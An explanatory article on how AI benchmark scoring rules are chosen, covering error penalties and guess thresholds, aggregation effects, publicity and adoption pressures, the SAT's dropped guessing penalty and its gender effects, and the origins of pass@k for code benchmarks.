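# How publicity and adoption shape the scoring rules of AI evaluations

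## What a scoring rule decides, and who chooses it

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks together with a scoring rule, the procedure for marking an AI system's responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, companies quote the results when they release a model, and journalists cite them as a sign of who is ahead. Two scoring rules applied to the same responses can rank different systems first, so whoever chooses the rule has some influence over who wins. Competition and marketing may affect that choice, as may practical concerns such as the cost of grading or the wish to compare scores with last year's.

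### The parts of a scoring rule

A scoring rule turns a system's responses into a score. It must specify how much credit each response earns, how many attempts the system gets, what counts as a solved task, and how item scores combine into one number. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues treat the test for a match with the answer key and the aggregation procedure as being as much a part of a benchmark's content as the questions.

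The usual credit scheme is the simplest. A correct answer earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the system's accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. An abstention, a response that declines to answer (such as "I don't know"), earns the same zero as a wrong answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tests six other schemes from educational testing on 31 language models, attributes the continued use of this one to its simplicity. Some of the six give partial credit for ruling out wrong options, or reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Another tells the model when its answer is wrong and lets it try again, with credit lost for every miss. That scheme's ranking of the models came closest to the one on Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies, but it also cost the most to run. Coding benchmarks score repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability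 that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Most maintainers decide what counts as correct by comparing the output with a stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else. Correctness is harder to decide for agents that carry out tasks with software tools, because sometimes an agent should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests this, found that some agents withheld every critical action but gave the user no explanation. Its main results count that silence as a failure. When the paper re-scored all 17 models with half credit for silence, the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809 and raised the score of one model,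 Kimi K2.5, by 24.1 percentage points. Other graders are cruder. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites the finding that graders of web agents give a zero both for abstaining and for exposing the user's credit card.

Aggregation can reorder a leaderboard too. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) shows this for mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Suppose one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three datasets and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second leads because it wins on two of the three. Adding a weaker model that scores 9, 9 and 9 leaves the first two tied, although their scores haven't changed, because the new model loses to the first on every dataset but beats the second on the last one.

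A plain average avoids this problem, but Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found it easier to game than mean win rate. They treated datasets as voters and models as candidates, and asked how many datasets a developer would have to train on for its model to rank first. For a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the plain average. Since each method has a weakness the other lessens or avoids, a maintainer could defend either in good faith.

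### The guess threshold

Credit for wrong answers deserves a closer look, because it changes what a system should do when it is unsure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. L is the error penalty. A system with probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

from answering, against 0 from abstaining. Answering pays when that expression is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the condition is

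p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the guess threshold. When L = 0, the threshold is zero and the rule is plain accuracy, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%.

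A maintainer can also choose a threshold t first and then deduct t/(1 − t) points per error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points because that rewards an assistant for answering only when it is at least 80% sure. Giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error creates the same incentive without negative marks, since adding a constant and rescaling turns one set of scores into the other. Formula scoring, the guessing penalty of older school and admission tests, sets L at 1/(n − 1) for n answer options, so that a blind guess gains nothing on average.

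*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) connects these penalties to the "proper" scoring rules of statistics, under which a forecaster does best by reporting honest probabilities. Each penalty is an elementary threshold score, up to scaling and a term that depends only on correctness, and proper scoring rules are mixtures of such scores. This is one reason to test at several values of L instead of looking for the right one.

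The derivation assumes that the system can estimate p, aims for the highest expected score, and has some way of knowing L. Kalai and colleagues therefore state the penalty in the question, which makes the rubric open. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately applies the penalty only after the products have answered, to measure how readily each one abstains as shipped.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. For example, model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while model B answers 45 correctly and guesses on the other 55, getting 11 right and 44 wrong. A scores 50 whatever the penalty, and B scores 56 − 44L, where L is the penalty for each wrong answer.

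| Error penalty L | Guess threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 50 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 75% | 50 | −76 |
| 9 | 90% | 50 | −340 |

Accuracy ranks B first, and a penalty of 1 ranks A first by a wide margin. The order flips where 56 − 44L = 50, at an L of about 0.14. B's guesses are right one time in five, so guessing raises its score on average as long as L is below 0.25. Between 0.14 and 0.25, A ranks first even though guessing still helps B. Under accuracy, A's developer could easily raise its score by having it guess on its 50 blanks. If those guesses were right as often as B's, A would score 60 without having learned anything.

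OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a real pair much like this one. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but a penalty of about 0.04 per wrong answer would erase that lead.

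Such pairs are probably not typical. *Check The Scoreboard* found that a guessing penalty ranked its 31 models much as accuracy did, while schemes based on eliminating options, stating probabilities or trying again changed the ranking more. Part of the reason the penalty changed little is that it can reorder models only if they abstain at different rates. When they all abstain equally often, a model with fewer right answers has correspondingly more wrong ones, so it ranks lower with or without the penalty. Even a penalty that leaves the order unchanged may affect how developers train later models.

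### Maintainers, developers and their audience

A benchmark's maintainer, the person or body that writes, runs or updates it, normally sets the scoring rule. Maintainers include university groups, independent laboratories, companies and sometimes model developers. Most have no backing from a public authority. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported that the industry had adopted several benchmarks as de facto standards because there were no official ones.

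A maintainer benefits from a rule mostly through its use, which brings citations, a place in launch announcements and perhaps money. *VERA-MH* (2026), the paper behind a mental-health benchmark, acknowledges that evaluations can bring publicity and funding, especially when they are released with a new model. Some maintainers also sell services to the companies they score, a conflict of interest that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes in its map of the field.

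Benchmark scores give developers something to announce. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 39 model releases from six developers in the year to October 2026 that reported at least one public coding benchmark. Even a developer that did not help design a benchmark chooses which results to publish and which figure becomes the headline metric, the one number that announcements, rankings and news stories repeat. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms have an incentive to push benchmark design towards their own strengths, and that this incentive grows as more depends on the scores. The argument rests on an economic model and does not show that any firm has acted on the incentive.

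The audience consists of buyers, investors and the press, who want different things from a scoring rule. A buyer gains most from a rule that penalizes errors according to the harm they would do in the buyer's own work. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Reporters need a result that fits in a sentence. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, O'Brien (2026) conveyed the model's standing in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* by reporting its first place in one of Arena's rankings and quoting Arena's chief executive.

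The commercial value of a high score is less clear than the announcements suggest. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against them, including engineers, policy researchers and one venture capitalist. They found that a poor score could end a project, but a good one seldom settled a product decision. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. The sample is small, and the interviews date from September 2024. Investors may respond more strongly to scores. Dave and colleagues assume in their framework that capital flows towards high scorers, but they did not measure this.

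### Two pressures, and how to recognise them

Publicity pressure is the incentive to choose scoring rules that produce simple, striking or favourable numbers to announce. Adoption pressure is a maintainer's incentive to choose rules that developers and users will agree to run and report. Even a maintainer with nothing to sell can face adoption pressure, because a benchmark that nobody runs has no influence.

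In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has made two fairly popular benchmarks, describes the pressure to get a benchmark adopted. He calls a single-number metric "critical" and cannot think of a great benchmark without one. He thinks the first version of HELM, a broad Stanford evaluation suite, had far too many metrics, and that BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, never became widely used because it was so inconvenient to run. Wei usually offers to run a new benchmark on other people's models. If a model does well, he writes, its makers will "like the eval and promote it".

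A stated reason like that is one kind of evidence, and it counts for more when it doesn't make the speaker look especially good. *AgentAbstain* explains that it scores silence as failure because a silent stall leaves the user with nothing to act on. This is a different kind of reason, based on the rule's merits, and the paper supports it by showing how the other rules would have affected the ranking.

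Timing also helps in judging whether a rule was chosen to favour someone. A maintainer who fixed the rule before seeing any results is hard to suspect of this, but a metric that first appears in the launch chart of a model that scores well on it invites more suspicion. Timing can easily mislead, though, because a revision that hurts a newcomer doesn't prove that anyone was targeting it. In October 2026, for example, another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, entered a prominent index by the testing company Artificial Analysis in fourth place and lost that place within days, when the company updated the index. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) called it a major blow.

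Benefiting from a scoring rule doesn't prove that a developer influenced it, since every rule benefits someone. Re-scoring the same responses under plausible alternatives is a useful check. If the ranking hardly changes, as with half credit in *AgentAbstain*, a favoured developer had little to gain. The choice of rule needs a better explanation if one developer's model rises only under that rule.

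Scoring rules are often chosen for good practical reasons. Exact matching is easy to run, and accuracy is easy to understand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares results across many benchmarks, generally uses whichever metric is closest to an accuracy out of 100%, and the need for comparable scores is enough to explain that choice. Anyone who attributes a rule to marketing must first show that ordinary reasons like these don't explain it well enough.

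Cheap, simple rules are also easy to adopt and announce, so most of the time every explanation predicts the same rule. The informative cases are those where the explanations predict different rules. If a grader already separates wrong answers from abstentions, adding an error penalty takes only a subtraction, so the cost of grading cannot explain why the headline metric lacks one. Extra attempts do cost money. Averaging over them reduces noise, which is a statistical reason to pay for them, but counting a task as solved because the best attempt succeeded needs a different justification. An appeal to statistics is also more convincing from a maintainer who reports uncertainty, and few do. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

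## The guessing penalty in American admission tests

American admission tests penalized wrong answers for decades before most of them stopped. The best known is the SAT, run by the College Board, a membership organization of schools and colleges. Until March 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point from the raw score for each wrong answer to a five-option question. Its rival, the ACT, deducted nothing. The College Board gave an educational reason for dropping the penalty, but by then the ACT had overtaken the SAT in test-takers, so competition is an obvious possible reason too. How likely that explanation is depends partly on whether the penalty was useful.

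### Where the quarter point comes from

The size of the deduction follows from a crude model of guessing, which Frary (1988) explains in a teaching guide, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. The model assumes that a student either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. Suppose each question has k options and the student picks at random on G questions. On average G/k of those answers will be right and G(k − 1)/k will be wrong, which makes one lucky hit for every k − 1 misses. The scorer can't tell a lucky hit from knowledge but can count the wrong answers, W, and so can estimate the lucky hits as W/(k − 1). Subtracting that estimate from the number of right answers, R, gives the formula score:

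R − W/(k − 1).

The deduction for each wrong answer is a quarter of a point with five options and a third of a point with four. In one of Frary's examples, a student taking a 50-question, five-option test gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. If the model holds, the student guessed blindly on 15 questions and got three right, and the deduction removes those three points, lowering the score from 25 to 22. Number-right scoring, the main alternative, counts only right answers, so the student would score 25.

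With this deduction, the guess threshold is exactly 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right, so answering is worthwhile whenever a student's knowledge raises the chance of being right above 1/k. A student who rules out m wrong options and picks at random among the rest gains m/[(k − 1)(k − m)] points on average. The gains on a five-option question are as follows.

| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Expected points, number-right | Expected points, formula |
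|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Formula scoring still rewards an educated guess, though less than number-right scoring does. In Frary's example, a student can rule out two options on each of 24 five-option questions. Guessing on all 24 should produce eight right answers and 16 wrong ones, for a net gain of four points.

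The correction doesn't remove luck. A student who guesses blindly on 20 five-option questions has about a one-in-five chance of gaining at least 2.5 points, and about the same chance of losing that much. Frary notes that an exceptionally lucky student does as well relative to everyone else under formula scoring as under number-right scoring, although many people believe otherwise.

The correction does not change the ranking of students if none of them leaves a blank, just as it does not change the ranking of language models that never abstain. On a test of N questions with k choices each, a student with R right answers then has W = N − R wrong ones, and the formula score becomes (kR − N)/(k − 1), which rises with R.

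The deduction for a wrong answer, 1/(k − 1), shrinks as the number of options, k, grows. A question with 100 equally plausible answers calls for a deduction of about a hundredth of a point. When students must produce the answer themselves, blind guesses hardly ever succeed, so there is almost nothing to correct. Accordingly, the SAT's mathematics sections took nothing off for wrong answers that students entered themselves. Anyone who wants a substantial penalty on open questions, as some maintainers of language-model benchmarks do, needs a different justification. The usual one is that errors do harm, in which case the right deduction depends on how much worse an error is than no answer, not on the number of options.

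### How the correction came into use

The formula arose as much from adoption pressure as from statistics, because multiple-choice tests had to satisfy teachers who were used to the older kind. When the new tests spread in the early twentieth century, Frary writes, critics objected that students could get answers right by guessing, and many educators regarded such points as "ill gotten". Scores also looked too high beside those from comparable short-answer tests, and the correction brought them down to a more familiar level.

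Frary considers "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. The corrected score isn't what a student would have earned without guessing, because students who eliminate a few options and then guess still gain points on average. It also doesn't estimate performance on a written test, where students must recall answers that they might only recognize in a list.

True-false tests used the simplest version, rights minus wrongs, which is the formula with k = 2. Adjusting every question separately by hand was impractical before computers, so makers of formula-scored tests gave every question the same number of options. Some people later mistook this practice for a general rule of good test design.

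According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 dissertation, formula scoring dates to the early 1900s, but the first real psychometric argument for it came only in 1975. The College Board introduced the SAT in 1926, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), founded in 1947, took over producing it. Freeman (1952) reviewed the existing experiments for ETS in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* and found that they supported no broad generalization. The SAT nevertheless used formula scoring for decades afterwards.

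The instructions to students changed more than the scoring formula did. For years test makers told students not to guess when unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that students who followed this advice lost points. For example, a student who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions can expect to get five right and ten wrong by guessing among the remaining options, a net gain of one and two-thirds points. Davis proposed telling students to answer whenever they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing wildly among all the options. By the late 1980s, according to Frary, nearly all formula-scored tests included advice of this kind.

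### Whether the penalty improved the scores

The 1975 argument is the best one for formula scoring. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at ETS, first circulated it in a 1974 research bulletin, *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. He called the old assumption, that students either know an answer or guess at random, "usually totally implausible". He replaced it with the weaker assumption that students would do no better than chance on the questions they leave blank if they had to answer them.

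Suppose a student leaves ten five-option questions blank because they have no idea of the answers. Number-right scoring would push the student to guess, which adds two points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Crediting two points for the ten blanks would give the same average without the random variation. Formula scoring has the same effect, because deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point per error on questions with k options ranks students exactly as crediting 1/k of a point per blank does. Under Lord's assumption, formula scores therefore estimate ability better than number-right scores whenever students leave blanks.

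Lord's bulletin called for studies to test the assumption, and the results conflicted. In a 1977 experiment that Frary summarizes, Cross and Frary had students answer questions they had earlier omitted under formula scoring. The students beat chance, and the size of their gains was related to personality. Rowley and Traub found in the same year that students who believed they knew nothing about a question could still beat chance on it. In 1984 Angoff and Schrader of ETS compared large equivalent groups of examinees and saw no reason to think that examinees would beat chance on questions they had omitted. Albanese then reanalyzed their data and estimated an above-chance success rate for one phase of the study.

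Even where the assumption fails, most students lose little. If a student would be right on 25% of the omitted questions instead of 20%, each blank lowers the expected score by about 0.06 of a point, and ten blanks lower it by about 0.6. This can matter near an admission cutoff, and some students leave far more blanks than others. Rowley and Traub worried more about these exceptions than about the average. If even a few students misjudge what they know, the test partly measures their judgment and nerve, which it wasn't meant to do.

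The gains from formula scoring look just as modest. *The Correction for Guessing* (Diamond and Evans, 1973) reviewed the research up to then and, according to Frary, found a wide range of seemingly contradictory results, many from studies with weak methods. Fifteen years later, Frary judged both the benefits and the harms to be generally minimal. He had also simulated six ways of scoring tests of moderate difficulty with ample time, and found that formula scoring had no discernible advantage in reliability (the consistency of scores) or validity (how well they measure what they should).

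One reason for the small effect is that the formula is meant to discourage guessing only when students can't eliminate any of the options. That is uncommon on a reasonable test, and some students guess anyway when it happens.

However, correlations may understate the value of the correction for guessing. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated how much validity a test loses without it. The loss was usually small as a change in correlation, but it could look larger when he converted it into the number of extra questions needed to make up for it. Testing time costs money, so a company might reasonably care about a gain that barely changes the correlation.

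*Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2016) measured this trade-off much later on the Turkish university entrance exam, which has five options per question and the same quarter-point deduction as the old SAT. It used real answer sheets to estimate how sure students had to be before they answered, then simulated the exam under other rules. In the simulations, removing the penalty lowered the average ability of the top scorers, and raising it sorted students more accurately. Raising the deduction from a quarter of a point to a full point improved precision about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions, according to VoxEU's summary, *Precision versus bias multiple choice exams*.

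The effect is large, but it comes from a penalty four times the size of the SAT's correction, which raises the guess threshold from 20% to 50%. It therefore supports a real error penalty more than the SAT's formula. The result also comes from a simulation, which assumes that students respond to the new rule as the model predicts.

The best rule may also depend on the length of the test. The Paris School of Economics describes a theoretical model in which number-right and formula scoring estimate ability with similar errors. Formula scoring removes some of the noise from guessing, while number-right scoring collects more answers. In the model, it is better to give a positive mark for a blank when the test has few questions, and a negative mark when it has many, so that even weak candidates answer.

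Frary thought the correction worth considering for highly speeded tests, on which many students run out of time, and for very difficult tests with low passing scores, on which many candidates have no basis for answering many of the questions. On a speeded test with number-right scoring, a student with ten questions left and a minute to go should answer all ten at random and expect two extra points, which are unrelated to ability. For both kinds of test, Frary wanted evidence that the correction improved the scores, and he wanted test makers to check first how many students it would harm.

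### Why a score maximizer never needs a blank

The penalty has a more basic weakness, which can be shown without data. A student's probabilities for the k options must add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/k. That is the guess threshold, so choosing this option never lowers the expected score. In decision theory terms, leaving a blank is weakly dominated for any student who has sensible probabilities and wants the highest expected score.

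Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) used this kind of analysis in *To Guess or Not to Guess* to argue for number-right scoring. Formula scoring reduces blind guessing only among students who follow the instruction not to guess blindly, and following it does nothing for their own scores. Whether students follow it depends on their temperament, what they want from the test and how well they judge their own uncertainty. Number-right scoring is less sensitive to these differences because every student gets the same advice, which is to answer every question.

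In a later working paper, *Scoring and Keying* (2004), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali were blunter, calling formula scoring "irrational" because it is still used despite a better alternative and doesn't eliminate guessing. The published version, *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005), presents formula scoring as a case study of how well-trained professionals can adopt an inferior method even when the stakes are high.

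The argument assumes that students can estimate their chances of being right reasonably well. Frary describes students who are drawn to a wrong option because they have learned something incorrect. They lose points, and a timid student with the same false belief does better by leaving the question blank. "Irrational" also seems too strong if Lord's assumption is even roughly right, because an examiner could then gain some precision from students who follow the instructions. The fairness objection would remain, because students who disobey would lose nothing by it.

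The argument also does not count against larger penalties. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a full point, a student who is 30% sure should leave it blank. Omitting is then the best choice for many students, whereas under the smaller penalty it could at best tie with guessing. But the score then depends much more on how accurately students judge their own knowledge.

The wording of a scoring rule can also affect whether people guess. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports three experiments in which people read about hypothetical tests and stated how certain they would need to be before answering. The certainty they required depended on whether the rule was described in terms of gains or losses, as the theory of framing predicts. Two mathematically equivalent formulas may therefore lead test-takers to leave different numbers of questions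 blank.

### Who leaves questions blank

Psychometricians had known since the 1970s that willingness to guess varied with personality. Economists later asked whether it also varied with sex, in which case the guessing penalty could be discriminatory as well as technically flawed. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Baldiga gave men and women practice questions from the SAT II history tests and varied whether wrong answers lost points. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

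Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in about 10,000 multiple-choice math tests. Wrong answers always scored zero, while blanks scored zero on half of the questions and one point on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys on both halves, and the point for blanks widened the difference by about 0.14 standard deviations. It also lowered girls' scores relative to boys' by about 0.05 standard deviations, which moved girls down around ten places in the ranking.

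Groups can differ in how often they skip questions without this noticeably affecting their results. In the Turkish data, a high-ability man skipped a question unless he was about 26% sure of the answer, and a high-ability woman unless she was about 27% sure. Akyol and colleagues concluded that removing the penalty would hardly change the share of men among top scorers. The two cutoffs lead to different choices only when a student's certainty falls between them, and skipping such a question lowers the score by about 0.08 of a point on average.

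A field experiment in Spain found no harm to women from guessing penalties. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (2016), Funk and Perrone gave more than 500 undergraduates a microeconomics final with one part that penalized wrong answers and one that did not, and randomized which questions carried the penalty. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how many questions students answered but not their overall scores.

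The largest real change came in Chile, where one national exam, the PSU, governed entry to most selective universities. Chile's Council of Rectors announced in *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments* that the December 2014 sitting would no longer deduct points for wrong answers. In *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020), Coffman and Klinowski compared students who took the exam before and after the change. Women had skipped considerably more questions than men, and the change cut that gap by 70%. It also narrowed gaps in scores, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Coffman and Baldiga are the same person, so the Chilean study and the experiment aren't wholly independent, but the Chilean study examines a scoring change in a real exam with university places at stake, which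 the experiment did not.

The guessing penalty had been one of several contributors to the gender gap in Chile's admission test scores. *Gender Gap in University Admission Test in Chile* still found gaps between 2014 and 2018 that continued to limit women's access to competitive universities and scientific fields.

These studies show that penalties often make women leave more blanks. Their findings differ on how much this affects scores, and the studies also differ in the size of the penalty, the pool of students and the stakes. Chile's test is the closest match to the SAT, with five options, a quarter-point deduction and university admission at stake, and the effect on high performers there was big enough to justify a change. The College Board couldn't have relied on the Chilean study, which appeared four years after the new SAT came into use, or on the Turkish one, which appeared a few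 months after.

Besides counting only right answers, a test can avoid rewarding willingness to guess by letting people spread their answer across the options according to how sure they are. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reports on an experiment that used this rule with money at stake, in which women scored higher than men. The rule records information about uncertainty that number-right and formula scoring don't, but students would have to learn a more complicated test.

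### How the College Board dropped it

The College Board changed its Advanced Placement exams first. In 2010 it announced that the multiple-choice sections of these subject exams, which let high-school students earn college credit, would count only right answers from May 2011. It calls this method rights-only scoring.

The SAT then dropped its deduction for wrong answers as part of a larger redesign. David Coleman, president of the College Board since October 2012, presented the plan in March 2014, and students first took the new test in March 2016. The redesign also cut the number of options from five to four, made the essay optional and replaced obscure vocabulary with words more common in college reading. The College Board said it ended the deduction so that students would give their best answer to every question without fear of losing points.

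This reason is consistent with the research. The deduction led some students to omit questions on which they had useful partial knowledge, and rights-only scoring makes the best strategy obvious. It also makes preparation a little fairer, since students no longer need a coach or a guidebook to tell them when to guess.

Behavior had little room to change, though. *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014), a post on the teaching blog Math with Bad Drawings, pointed out that the typical student already answered 24 of every 25 questions. Students could earn a solid score of about 600 per section by answering only two-thirds of the questions, and many would have done better to slow down, but almost none did. The blog had at first criticized the change but concluded that a penalty on top of the reward for right answers was redundant and confusing.

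The same figure weakens the statistical case for keeping the deduction. With one blank in 25, formula scores and number-right scores rank most students almost identically. Any gain in precision under Lord's argument had to come from the blanks, and there were few of them. The College Board could drop the penalty with very little loss in the quality of its scores, so even a minor benefit to students or to sales would have been enough reason to do so.

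### How much the ACT explains

The SAT was under commercial pressure when the College Board announced the redesign. In the high school class of 2012, about 1,666,000 students had taken the ACT, which passed the SAT for the first time, by fewer than 2,000 students. A year later the lead was well over 100,000. Colleges generally accepted either test, so students could choose the one they found less intimidating. A test that deducts points for mistakes is at a disadvantage when students choose this way, even if the deduction is neutral on average. Frary had noted long before that many people misread the deduction as a punishment for guessing.

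The timing supports the commercial explanation. Number-right scoring had strong published support by 1993, and ETS had studied the practical side even earlier. *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores* (Angoff and Schrader, 1981) investigated whether a test could switch rules without changing what its scores meant, using the SAT and the GMAT business-school exam among others. The SAT didn't switch for another 35 years. No major finding about guessing appeared between 2012 and 2014 to explain the decision, but the SAT's position in the market had changed. Several other parts of the redesign, including the optional essay and the closer fit with school courses, also made the SAT more like the ACT.

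Competition probably explains the redesign as a whole better than it explains the removal of the guessing penalty. The ACT owed much of its growth to states that paid for all their students to take it in school. State education departments that buy tests in bulk consider price and fit with the curriculum, and a quarter-point deduction is unlikely to have mattered much in comparison. New state contracts were an important reason the SAT regained the lead among the class of 2018, with about 2.1 million test-takers to the ACT's 1.9 million. These totals don't measure what the scoring change contributed.

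The College Board also could not have dropped the guessing penalty to advertise higher scores. Removing the deduction raises raw scores, but the College Board converts them to a fixed scale through statistical equating, which accounts for the change. It also published tables linking scores on the new test to scores on the old one. The publicity value came from the announcement itself, because the end of the guessing penalty was easy to explain and sounded generous.

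The redesign also made it easier to drop the penalty. The problem that Angoff and Schrader had studied, a break in the meaning of the scale, matters most when everything else about a test stays the same, and in 2016 the College Board was changing the content and the scale anyway. Concern about the scale may also explain why it kept the deduction on the SAT Subject Tests, separate exams in fields such as chemistry and history, until it discontinued them in 2021. The commercial explanation predicts the same thing, because the ACT had no equivalent of those tests. The decision to keep the deduction there is mainly evidence against the idea that the College Board had come to regard the penalty as unacceptable in principle.

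The commercial explanation fits the Advanced Placement exams less well. The College Board announced the change to these exams two years before the ACT took the lead, and they faced no competitor of similar reach in American high schools. The organization may already have been watching the ACT's growth and used these exams as a trial. A simpler explanation is that its specialists had come to prefer rights-only scoring and applied it where they could.

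Chile changed its rule even though its exam had no rival. The GRE, the American graduate admission test that ETS runs, apparently did the same. Its General Test moved to number-right scoring in the early 1980s, about the time of Angoff and Schrader's research, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite it as a test that scores wrong and omitted answers alike. Professional schools had their own exams, but in the arts and sciences the GRE had no competitor comparable to the ACT. ETS kept the deduction on the GRE's Subject Tests for decades afterwards, so a testing body can drop a penalty from its main exam and keep it on smaller ones without pressure from a competitor.

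The GRE and Chilean cases show that a testing body could give up formula scoring without pressure from competitors. Competition may still have mattered for the SAT, because the College Board had the arguments and technical studies against the penalty for decades and acted on them only when it was losing ground. Most likely, research had made the penalty easy to give up, and competition helped determine when the College Board did so.

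## Counting attempts at code: from pass@k to pass^k

A language model can attempt the same question hundreds of times, whereas a student taking the SAT answers each question once. The model's attempts differ because it generates words partly at random. The number of attempts a scoring rule allows therefore became an important choice, first in programming tests, where a computer can easily check each attempt by running the code.

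### From search budgets to HumanEval

Counting attempts came from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary words, into C++. Its main metric, the "success rate at B", was the share of programs the system got right within a budget of B trials. In each trial, the system compiled one candidate program and ran it on some public test cases. The system still had to settle on one final program, which was then run on hidden tests as well. Counting trials instead of hours kept the comparison fair between laboratories with different computers. A budget of 100 trials raised the success rate to 44.7%, from about 25% for the system's first choice alone. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same kind of budget on the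 same data.

OpenAI researchers turned this into the metric that coding benchmarks now use. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a model trained on public code. A separate production version of Codex ran GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. The researchers also released HumanEval, 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex's training data already contained solutions to many published ones.

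The pass@k metric counts a problem as solved if at least one of the k programs a model writes for it passes all the tests. The model doesn't have to choose among its attempts. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best program.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced Codex, gives good reasons for running tests instead of comparing each program with a reference solution. Many different programs can do the same job, and Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than its right ones. The paper's reason for allowing many attempts, that repeated sampling approximates how programmers try approaches and fix bugs, is weaker. A programmer who fixes a bug learns from the failed attempt, whereas each of Codex's samples started from scratch.

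The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table. Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions, rose from 37.7% with one attempt to 77.5% with 100. The researchers adjusted the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to suit k, the number of attempts. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts help when only one has to work. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores can therefore come from different temperature settings.

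Although OpenAI had a product to promote, the abstract gives 28.8% first and states that the higher figure took 100 samples per problem, so there is little sign that publicity pressure shaped the metric.

### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the c samples that passed, and calculated how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

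pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, three pass, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

A shortcut is to take the observed success rate, c/n, and calculate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In the example this gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. This amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

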